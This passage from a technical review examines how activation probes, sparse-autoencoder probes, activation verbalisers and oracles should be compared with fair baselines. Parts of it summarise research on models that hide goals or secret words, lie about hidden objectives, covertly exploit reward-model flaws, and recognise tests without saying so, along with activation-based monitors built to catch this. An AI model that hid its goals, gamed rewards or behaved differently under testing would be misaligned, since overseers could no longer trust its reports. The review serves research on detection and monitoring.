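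A linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of prompts when there are few prompts and many activations per prompt, so very small datasets need another check. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trains a linear classifier to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 others, using 4,096 activations per prompt, and measures accuracy on the same 48 prompts. The paper therefore adds "null probes", which separate unrelated topics such as food and technology. If they score as high as the political probe, its accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to politics.

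Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag and so rewards pure memorisation in a way that real language does not. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so that a probe scores worse if it needs many examples or a complicated rule.

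### Learned features and plain logistic regression

Control tasks test whether a probe is too flexible. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes improve when restricted to features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms. Kantamneni and colleagues expected such features to help when the training data were poor.

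Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained on the original activations with the same labels. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on the test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options.

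With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Reducing the training data to as few as two examples or varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% gave the SAE probes no meaningful advantage. In separate comparisons, plain logistic regression did better on average than the SAE probes when some training labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

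The test sets had the same imbalance as the training sets, but AUROC does not measure how well either kind of probe would set its cut-off. That can be a problem when researchers give rare examples extra weight in training, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are positive and each positive counts 99 times as much as a negative. The probe effectively trains on a balanced dataset, so by the prior-shift identity its log-odds are too high by log 99, or about 4.6, for data in which 1% of examples are positive.

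An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues had found SAE probes slightly better than the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues traced one possible reason to how the probes combined information from different tokens. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, while the baseline still read one token, this rose to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline access to all tokens too, with the score

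Σₜ wₜ · (v · hₜ)

where hₜ holds the activations at token t, v is the probe's direction, and the weights wₜ are learned and add up to one. Once both sides could choose between one token and all of them, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets. More than half of the apparent wins had disappeared.

Both sides had the same labels and activations, so the labels cannot explain an SAE advantage in these comparisons. The comparisons do not test for latent knowledge, because none of the baselines is the model's own answer. A high score also may not reflect the intended task. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 by responding mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression learned the same shortcut.

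*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduced the gap on artificial data whose true features are known. Ordinary probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, which suggests that SAEs lose information that the activations contain. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) agrees that the stronger baseline reduced the SAE advantage, but notes that studies differ in their features and classifiers too, so the baseline may not explain every disagreement.

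### Facts that models rank correctly but do not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared probes directly with what models express. They collected many possible answers to each question and measured how often a scoring method S put a right answer above a wrong one:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which S ranks the right answer higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them put the right answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability that the model would mark them correct when asked to check them did so in five pairs, and ranking them with a probe did so in all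 eight.

K works like AUROC within a single question, so it is not affected by the question's difficulty or by a general preference for marking answers correct. It also does not depend on the ratio of wrong to right answers, which was about 60 to 1. Neither a bad threshold nor unbalanced labels can therefore explain the result.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The baselines were the model's probability of writing an answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the checking prompt. The probe had a higher K than all three for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best baseline's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

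The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, while the baselines used no labels. Using labels to fit a threshold or a positive slope would not help the baselines, because neither changes the order of the answers. A matched test would put labelled examples in the checking prompt or fine-tune the model to check answers. The prompt also asked for the letter "A" or "B" instead of a word, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can disrupt a model's scores. The checking prompt was the best baseline throughout, but different wording might have narrowed its gap with the probe.

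The labels may also contain a shortcut. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on right answers that exactly matched the dataset's answer and wrong answers sampled at high temperature. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer tidy, standard names. The correct answers they added to the test also had the dataset's standard form. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text would show how much this matters.

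In the most striking result, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one in 9% of questions, even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Luck can't explain many of these cases, since questions about spouses had more than 200 wrong candidates on average. A preference for likely answers can't explain them either, because the model was very unlikely to produce these answers. Unless the probe recognized the correct answers by their standard names, the activations contained information about facts that the models almost never expressed.

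The practical gain was smaller. Taking the model's most likely word at each step gave 21.2% accuracy, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples gave 23.7%, a relative improvement of 12%. But choosing the sample with the highest probability gave 22.3%, only 1.4 points less than the probe. For Gemma, the model with the largest gap in K, the probe added only 0.5 points.

Later work suggests that reasoning can recover some of these facts without a probe. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that letting a model reason first produces correct answers to simple factual questions that were otherwise practically unreachable. The extra text allows more computation, and related facts that the model writes down can lead it to the right answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but failed to recall, compared with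 5% to 15% of facts they had not encoded. This supports the view that models store facts they do not readily state, but it means that a prompt without reasoning is now a weak baseline.

### Advantages that remain

Some studies look for latent knowledge only in questions that the model answers wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 73.9% of such cases, far above chance. But the model's own accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so a probe that makes different errors will always look better than the model. On the logic task, where gains and losses can both be counted, the model with 4 billion parameters made 82 errors in 1,200 trials, and the probe corrected 52 of them. The probe made 60 errors overall, so it must also have missed about 30 questions that the model answered correctly. The net gain was 22 questions, or 1.8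 percentage points.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did. A probe scored each response from its first 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer. It scored the correct response higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline that used output probabilities and features of the question. The difference is large, but there were only 73 pairs, and the 95% interval for the probe runs from 64% to 83%.

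The advantage may also be larger when a probe predicts something about the model itself. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations predicted whether a model would refuse or invent an answer 7.4 points better than a classifier trained on the words of the prompt. The gain for predicting correctness was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that the model's computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode that outcome, whereas whether an answer is true depends on the world.

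Lies are similar, although the text often reveals them too. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes separating honest from deceptive responses. According to a summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcript, even though the team had spent more effort refining the probes than the GPT-4o baseline.

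In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), two models gave matching denials that they had a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so its denials were lies and the other model's were true. Someone reading only the denials could do no better than guess which were lies, but a probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe might have responded to some other difference between the models, but this is less likely because it had learned from a broad collection of other falsehoods. The result does not rule out that the models' output probabilities also differed, since two models can write the same words with different degrees of confidence.

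## Activation descriptions compared with reading the input

Researchers train a probe to answer one question, chosen in advance. Other methods let people ask about a target model's activations in plain English, using a second language model, called a verbaliser, to turn the activations into text. Their developers present this text as a view of what the target knows or is computing. But activations also encode the input the target has just read, and the verbaliser has its own knowledge, so a correct description may reveal nothing about the target.

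### Two kinds of verbaliser

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a method that needs no training when the verbaliser is a copy of the target. The researcher runs the target on a text and copies the activations of one token at one layer. The researcher then inserts these activations into the verbaliser while it processes a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The verbaliser's continuation of this prompt is the description.

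Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the verbaliser instead. Barez and colleagues explain that a commercial language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with a question about the prompt and the answer. The target processes the control prompt, and the verbaliser learns to produce the answer from the target's activations. LIT uses the activations of every token at a layer, so its verbaliser receives much more input than one in Patchscopes.

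Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether activation descriptions contain privileged information, which they define as information that inspecting a model's internals reveals and prompting does not. This standard is stricter than the one for latent knowledge, which a better prompt may bring out.

### A baseline without activations

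Li and colleagues used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of both methods. The target reads a text that mentions a subject, and the verbaliser has to supply a fact about it: a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's position or sport, the company behind a product, or a star's constellation. A response counts as correct if the right answer appears in its first 20 tokens. The missing baseline gives the verbaliser the original text and the question, but no activations.

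| Method | What the verbaliser gets | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | Activations of one token | 38% | 27% |
| Input-only baseline | The original text | 64% | 68% |

The target and the verbaliser were versions of the same model, so the baseline is also the target's ordinary answer to the question. On average, LIT recovered no more than a user would get by asking the target directly.

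The gap between LIT and the baseline varied by task. With Llama, LIT beat the baseline by 7 points on athletes' positions and 8 on their sports, but trailed by 13 on the origins of dishes. Part of LIT's lead may come from answer length, because its training teaches the verbaliser to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

The Patchscopes scores are less reliable. Li and colleagues followed the usual procedure: they inserted the activations into each of the verbaliser's layers in turn and counted a question as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it had 32 attempts at each question. With a single attempt, accuracy was only about 10%. The results also changed when the researchers ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel. Llama's average rose from 38% to 49%, which is still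 15 points below the baseline.

### Rebuilding the input from activations

LIT could match the baseline without using the target's knowledge if the activations let the verbaliser work out what the input said. Li and colleagues tested whether they contain enough information for this:

1. Train a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages of text to reproduce each passage from its activations at layer 15.
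2. Use it to rebuild the inputs of the six factual tasks, which it has not seen.
3. Give an ordinary chat model the rebuilt text and the question, but no activations.

Text rebuilt from the activations of all tokens nearly matched the original, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. Answers based on it were 64% accurate with Llama, the same as LIT, and 68% with Ministral.

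A single token's activations gave a much rougher copy, with a BLEU score of 13 from the better of two inverters. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which names the wrong stadium but is still about football. Answers based on such copies were 31% accurate on average, compared with 38% for Patchscopes with 32 attempts. On constellations they were only 5% accurate, probably because those questions depend on the star's exact name.

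Li and colleagues write that inversion always does better when both methods use a single layer, but their figures include exceptions. Using layer 15, LIT was 68% accurate on athletes' positions and 83% on sports, compared with 58% and 76% for answers from the text rebuilt by inversion. The experiment shows that a method that only rebuilds the input could score about as well as LIT on average, so accuracy on these tasks can't establish whether LIT is also rebuilding the input internally.

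### When the two models know different facts

A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbaliser hasn't. Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on 500 short biographies and interviews per person but did not show them to the verbaliser. At test time, the target received only "My name is" followed by a name.

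The data has three versions. In the first, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. The third uses invented names and facts, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. The table gives accuracy with Llama, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

| Facts taught to the target | Input-only baseline | Patchscopes | LIT |
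|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With typical facts, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the baseline. With shuffled facts it was right only 3% of the time, so most of its success with typical facts must have come from guessing where a name is common. Without the other two versions, this guessing would have looked like knowledge extracted from the target. Li and colleagues also found that LIT's descriptions of the shuffled target matched the original facts, which that target had never learned, better than the shuffled facts it had learned.

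Beating an input-only baseline is therefore not enough if the baseline is at a disadvantage, as this one may have been because its answers were longer. Patchscopes' 12% on shuffled facts has a similar explanation. It comes mostly from sports and board games, which have few plausible answers, and a question counts as correct if any of 32 outputs names the right game. If each output had an independent 1% chance of doing so, more than a quarter of the questions would count as correct.

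The researchers then reversed the roles by teaching the verbaliser about invented people, with at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact, and using a target that had not been taught about them. Apart from lucky guesses, an accurate description of this target should contain none of those facts, but LIT scored 27% on average and Patchscopes 37%. When the target had learned the facts too, LIT scored 24% and Patchscopes 35%. The comparison is rough because the second pair of scores is for people held out of training, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

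These results are strong evidence that verbalisers can output their own knowledge as if it were the target's, but weaker evidence that they miss knowledge present in the activations. Li and colleagues checked that the target could usually complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", which shows that it had learned the facts. But the target may not have retrieved that person's favourite board game when it read "My name is Gravos Brixuna". A probe trained with labels was right only 25% of the time on the version with at most ten answers, so it is unclear how much of the knowledge was in the activations. The invented facts also required the verbaliser to produce names it had never seen, so the shuffled facts are the fairer test.

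A verbaliser from another model family could also separate the two sources of knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, it averaged 8% accuracy on the original six tasks and, in one error, named Japan as paella's country of origin. They caution that more training might help.

If reading the input is enough to match a method's score, the test does not require information from inside the model, but the activations may still contain such information. For example, the probes of Gekhman and colleagues ranked some correct answers first even though the models almost never wrote them.

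### Secrets that the prompt does not contain

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that a method reading activations can only beat one reading the transcript if the information is in the activations and does not follow from the input. Secrets that researchers fine-tune into a model meet this condition.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) had used such secrets in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a LIT verbaliser trained on more varied data, about a million examples including yes-no questions and tasks that involve predicting nearby words. In the Taboo test, each of 20 target models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The oracle had not been trained on any fine-tuned target, so neither the prompt nor its own weights contained the secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method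 that reads activations.

The text-only baseline was harder to beat. It began the target's message with words such as "The secret is" and let the target finish it. The oracle matched or beat the best text-only method on two of three tasks and did worse on the third. One task, where the oracle led the earlier activation methods by 59% to 52%, may also have a shortcut. The target's prompt contains its secret instruction, encoded in base64. Karvonen and colleagues write that the prompt alone does not reveal the secret, but base64 is a public code that a capable model may be able to read.

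*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out text inversion more directly. It runs the same text through three fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a different secret word, and gets three different answers from the same verbaliser. Reconstructing the text cannot explain these differences, since the text is the same each time.

Researchers can also run a model and a fine-tuned copy on the same text and subtract the original's activations from the copy's, which removes much of what the text contributes to both. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on models fine-tuned to misbehave, for example by giving bad medical advice. Descriptions of the differences scored well above a text-only baseline, but an existing technique that needs no trained verbaliser did better on average than either kind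 of trained verbaliser.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) released AObench, a set of tests, with *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and tried to choose tasks that text inversion would not solve. In one test, the oracle explains why the model Qwen3-8B is about to change direction in its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the activations of only the last token, and 2.10 when given those of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it read the full text and answered the same question. A comparison with a text reader can therefore underrate the oracle if the oracle is given activations from too few tokens. But Bauer and colleagues also found that in many settings, reading the model's written reasoning leads to the same insight.

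They also found a threshold error like the small model's on the logic task. Earlier work had reported that oracles did little better than chance at tasks such as detecting flattery. On one such task, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question, so their accuracy did not reflect how well they ranked the examples.

### How far the descriptions can be trusted

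An oracle can read real information from activations and still give many false answers. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five measures of confidence. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples worked best and needed only five labelled secret words to tune. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better.

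Oracles can also miss information that the activations contain, so an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the target model does not represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. Some of these oracles failed to name the word, although an oracle without this extra training could recover it from the same kind of activations.

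The wording of a question may also suggest an answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) therefore has the verbaliser describe the activations before it receives any question, and a separate model answers from that description. A person can then check what the answer was based on, but the description could still be a copy of the input.

Natural language autoencoders also produce descriptions without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into text, a second turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the two activations match closely. Copying the input into the description would be one way to achieve this. The descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they must be under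 500 tokens and many inputs are longer, so they cannot always copy all of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably score high on their five main tests, and they use those tests only to compare autoencoders with one another.

Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model is a more demanding test. Marks and colleagues had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could identify the cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the study, which was not in the prompts. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also been trained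 on the study. That matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it leaves open whether the model was representing the study at that moment or the verbaliser supplied the name from its own weights.

The same team used descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests as tests. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested. This measure of test recognition depends at least partly on the model's state, because pushing the model's activations towards or away from a "being tested" direction raised or lowered it on all six tests tried. The verbaliser might also have recognised a test from fragments of its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test might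 also work, so that question is a natural baseline.

Baselines that read text may become weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

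## Which comparisons a claim should report

Most of the gains in the earlier sections shrank once a baseline received something that only the new method had used, such as labels, a corrected threshold or a better prompt. Other fields have the same problem. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to solve equations of fluid flow more efficiently with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. They judged that 60 of the articles (79%) used a weak baseline. They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the machine-learning method in seven. These figures apply only to their field, but other fields can use their definition of a fair comparison as one that neither overestimates nor underestimates the performance of either method.

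### The information each method uses

For latent knowledge, a fair comparison starts with a list of the information available to each method:

| Method | Correct labels | Label shares | Test-batch statistics | Choice between two labellings | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw zero-shot (Burns and colleagues) | None | None | None | Not needed | Average over about nine wordings |
| Calibrated zero-shot (Burns and colleagues) | None | Assumes equal shares | Median score | Not needed | The same wordings |
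| CCS, untrained probe, principal component | Only to choose the labelling | Assume equal shares | Average activations | Made with test labels | The same wordings |
| Random-label prompt (Shrivastava and colleagues) | None | Half "True", half "False" | None | Not needed | Stray space removed |
| ICM (Wen and colleagues) | In one consistency rule | Equal wherever comparisons appear in both directions | None | Not needed | Stray space left in |
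| Prompted monitor (McKenzie and colleagues) | A development set | None | None | Not needed | Best of four templates |
| Labelled probe (McKenzie and colleagues) | A training set | Learned from the labels | None | Settled by the labels | None |

The baseline should get every advantage the new method gets. This rule is an inference from the cases in earlier sections, and it isn't always possible to follow. For example, a choice between two labellings is no use to a zero-shot prompt, because "Yes" and "No" already have meanings. Researchers can then remove the advantage from the new method instead. Shrivastava and colleagues did this twice. They did not make test answers consistent with one another, since a real user may have only one answer to check. They also considered it unfair to report ICM's accuracy at the peak of its search.

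A model may also have been trained on human labels before the methods are compared. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions zero-shot, so Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned both on MNLI, a labelled entailment dataset, then applied CCS and the zero-shot baseline to the same fine-tuned models. The comparison was fair in this respect, but both scores depended on human labels.

A table of results for activation descriptions needs two more columns, one for the input text and one for the number of attempts. If a method gets 32 attempts at each question, its baseline should also get 32.

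Tuning effort is harder to put in a table, but it can matter as much as labels. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the best new probe designs reached a median AUROC of 0.975 across a collection of datasets. A linear probe reached 0.814, using settings from work on probes with at least ten times as many parameters. A logistic regression from earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues reached 0.944. The new designs therefore beat the badly tuned baseline by 16 points but the well-tuned one by only 3. The paper reports both baselines and uses the stronger one for its main comparison.

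### Comparisons in order of cost

The table lists the comparisons roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. Those marked "Inference" follow from published results but are not explicitly recommended in the source.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Where it applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Does the method beat always giving the more common answer? | Every method with a fixed set of answers | Inference |
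| Raw zero-shot with a checked prompt | What does the model say when asked plainly? | Every method | Inference from Shrivastava and colleagues |
| Prior-corrected zero-shot | How much of the gain comes from the threshold? | Probes, prompting methods, descriptions that answer yes or no | Inference from Burns and colleagues |
| Random-label prompt | How much comes from showing the task and answer format? | Prompting methods; probes of base models | Inference from Shrivastava and colleagues |
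| Untrained probe | Would almost any direction work? | Unlabelled probes; useful for labelled ones | Recommendation of Roger |
| Principal components | Does the special training objective help? | Unlabelled probes | Inference from Farquhar and colleagues |
| Matched-label baseline | Does the gain come from the labels or the activations? | Labelled probes; any other method that uses labels | Inference |
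| Input-only baseline | Could a reader of the text do as well? | Activation descriptions; labelled probes | Li and colleagues call for controls of this kind |

The order of comparisons depends on the method. An input-only baseline requires one extra prompt per question for an activation description, but may require training a separate text classifier for a labelled probe.

Researchers can check a prompt by looking at the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability where the answer should begin. If these are not answer words, as happened with the stray space in the ICM prompts, the prompt needs fixing. Wording matters even when the format is right. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models detect invented citations, compares four wordings on four models. Changing only the wording moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed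 the ranking of the models.

There are two reasonable ways to handle the wording of the baseline's prompt. McKenzie and colleagues tried four templates on a development set, kept the best one for each model, and tested on separate data. This works for a comparison with a labelled probe, which needs labels anyway. If the claim is that a method works without labels, choosing the prompt with labels would give the baseline an advantage, so researchers can instead report the average and spread over several wordings, as Burns and colleagues did. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised methods also depend on the prompt, so researchers need to handle the new method's prompt in the same way.

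Researchers have to measure the score of an untrained probe for each task. Random probes averaged 75% accuracy in Roger's experiments on easy datasets. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, random directions had an AUROC close to 0.5 at every layer of six models when separating a test dataset from ordinary conversations. Part of this difference comes from the scoring rule, since random directions average 0.5 on any data unless the researcher may choose between labellings. The scores in the 2026 paper stayed close to 0.5 in all ten repetitions, which is more informative than their average. If researchers may choose the labelling for a new method, they must do the same for each random probe.

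A matched-label baseline gives the prompt or fine-tuned model the same number of labeled examples as the probe, preferably at several training-set sizes. Refitting the probe on shuffled training labels also helps. *Intention Collapse* (2026) includes such a check on probes of models solving reasoning problems. In one case, the probe ranked its training examples perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.57 on the test set. With shuffled labels it reached 0.53, so the 0.57 is hardly evidence that the probe found anything.

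An input-only baseline is most informative when the examples resemble one another. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies whether activations show that a model is about to intervene in a conversation. Its examples of intervention came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the other examples came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart. When the comparison stayed within one type of scenario, the apparent result from before the model's reasoning disappeared, since the probe did little better than a text-only baseline. The probe still scored close to the maximum on activations from after the reasoning.

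### Label shares in training and test data

Label balance in the training set affects what a method learns, while label balance in the test set affects batch statistics, accuracy and precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive). Researchers should vary the two separately, because if a method fails when both change at once, the cause could be a badly learned direction, a misplaced threshold or both.

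This rule is an inference from experiments that changed only the label shares in the training data, such as those of Canavan and colleagues. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* also varies these shares but keeps the test set half positive. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples raised the average AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers, compared with training on equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007.

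This doesn't contradict the finding that imbalance harmed CCS. These probes were trained with labels, and their unbalanced training sets were much larger than the balanced ones, with up to 1,750 negative examples instead of ten or fewer. Angsten and Hays created imbalance in their CCS tests by discarding examples. A paper should therefore state whether it kept the total number of examples constant or only the number of rare ones.

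Testing a method at different label shares may require no new test data. If the method scores each question separately and has a fixed threshold, its accuracy and precision at any share can be calculated from its true-positive and false-positive rates on balanced data, provided that the change is a pure prior shift. This calculation doesn't work for CCS, batch calibration and forced splits, because their thresholds move with the composition of the batch. Testing them requires new batches of the same size with different label shares, which can be fixed or drawn at random, as in the image tests with Dirichlet draws. The shares tested should include those expected in use.

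The test examples also need to resemble the intended use. Canavan and colleagues recommend test sets that include the difficulties found in the most important applications. For a detector of rare sabotage, the test set would contain mostly harmless examples and have prominent features unrelated to harm.

### Thresholds chosen without test labels

A threshold chosen to maximise accuracy on the test set partly fits chance patterns in that set. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measures the resulting error by drawing many samples from a large population. The best cut-off for the whole population was a score of 8 or higher. In samples of 100 people, the cut-off that looked best ranged from 2 to 21, and using the same sample to choose the cut-off and estimate sensitivity, the share of true cases detected, overstated sensitivity by 6.4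 percentage points. With 1,000 people, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11, and the overstatement fell to 1.8 points. A cut-off of 8 fixed in advance gave accurate estimates on average.

Studies of latent knowledge should therefore not use test labels to set a threshold for either the new method or the baseline. Nor should they use test labels to choose the layer or prompt, to choose between labellings, or to decide when to stop training. *Intention Collapse* fixes its layers in advance for this reason. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* keeps the probe settings fixed in its main results, because someone with only a few positive examples could not spare any for tuning.

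Researchers can set the threshold using labelled development data if they have any. Otherwise, they can state an assumed label share before looking at the results and set the threshold to match. They can then repeat the calculation with other shares to show how much the result depends on that assumption.

### Precision when positives are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. On a balanced test set of 1,000 cases, it flags 450 of the 500 positives and 50 of the 500 negatives. Its precision is 450/500, or 90%. If only 1% of cases are positive, it flags 9 of the 10 positives and 99 of the 990 negatives. Precision is then 9/108, or 8.3%.

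*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the share of positive cases, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

For this detector, the results per 10,000 cases are:

| Positive share | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
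| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 90% | 99.9% |

Accuracy stays at 90% throughout because the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of case, so accuracy alone would hide the problem. The formula is easier to use when written as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] · [TPR / FPR]

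When 1% of cases are positive, 90% precision requires a true-positive rate 891 times the false-positive rate. With the same 90% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

The odds form also shows that, as long as two detectors' rates stay the same, the one with the larger ratio of TPR to FPR has the higher precision at any positive share. Consistent with this, varying the share of invented citations from 1% to 5% in *HALLMARK* hardly changed the ranking. Each tool's precision still depends on the share. At 2%, which the paper describes as realistic for academic conferences, the best tools found one invented citation for every six to ten flags. The most aggressive tools found fewer than one for every 35 flags, though they caught at least 87% of the invented citations.

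A detector that catches more positives can still be the worse choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. When 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 56.5% and the ensemble 12.8%, mainly because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that papers reporting precision state the share of positive cases they assume and give results for a plausible range of shares, since the true share is rarely known. The precision needed depends on what happens after a case is flagged. Even if most alarms are false, it can be worthwhile to confirm a large bank transfer by phone, but not to block routine calls.

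### Numbers to report

Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC as the default for yes-no questions to activation oracles, partly because it changes less than accuracy does when the question is reworded. We infer that a claim should also report accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance.

When positives are rare, some researchers prefer average precision, which is the mean of the precision values measured at each positive as the threshold is lowered. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulated example in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is 0.32, and recommends reporting both if the choice is unclear. Unlike AUROC, average precision has a baseline that changes with the data, because random guessing gets a score equal to the share of positives. A score of 0.32 is therefore barely above chance if 30% of cases are positive, but far above it if 1% are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under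 Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common view that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is always better for unbalanced data. For a monitor, a more direct measure is the share of positives it catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports alongside AUROC.

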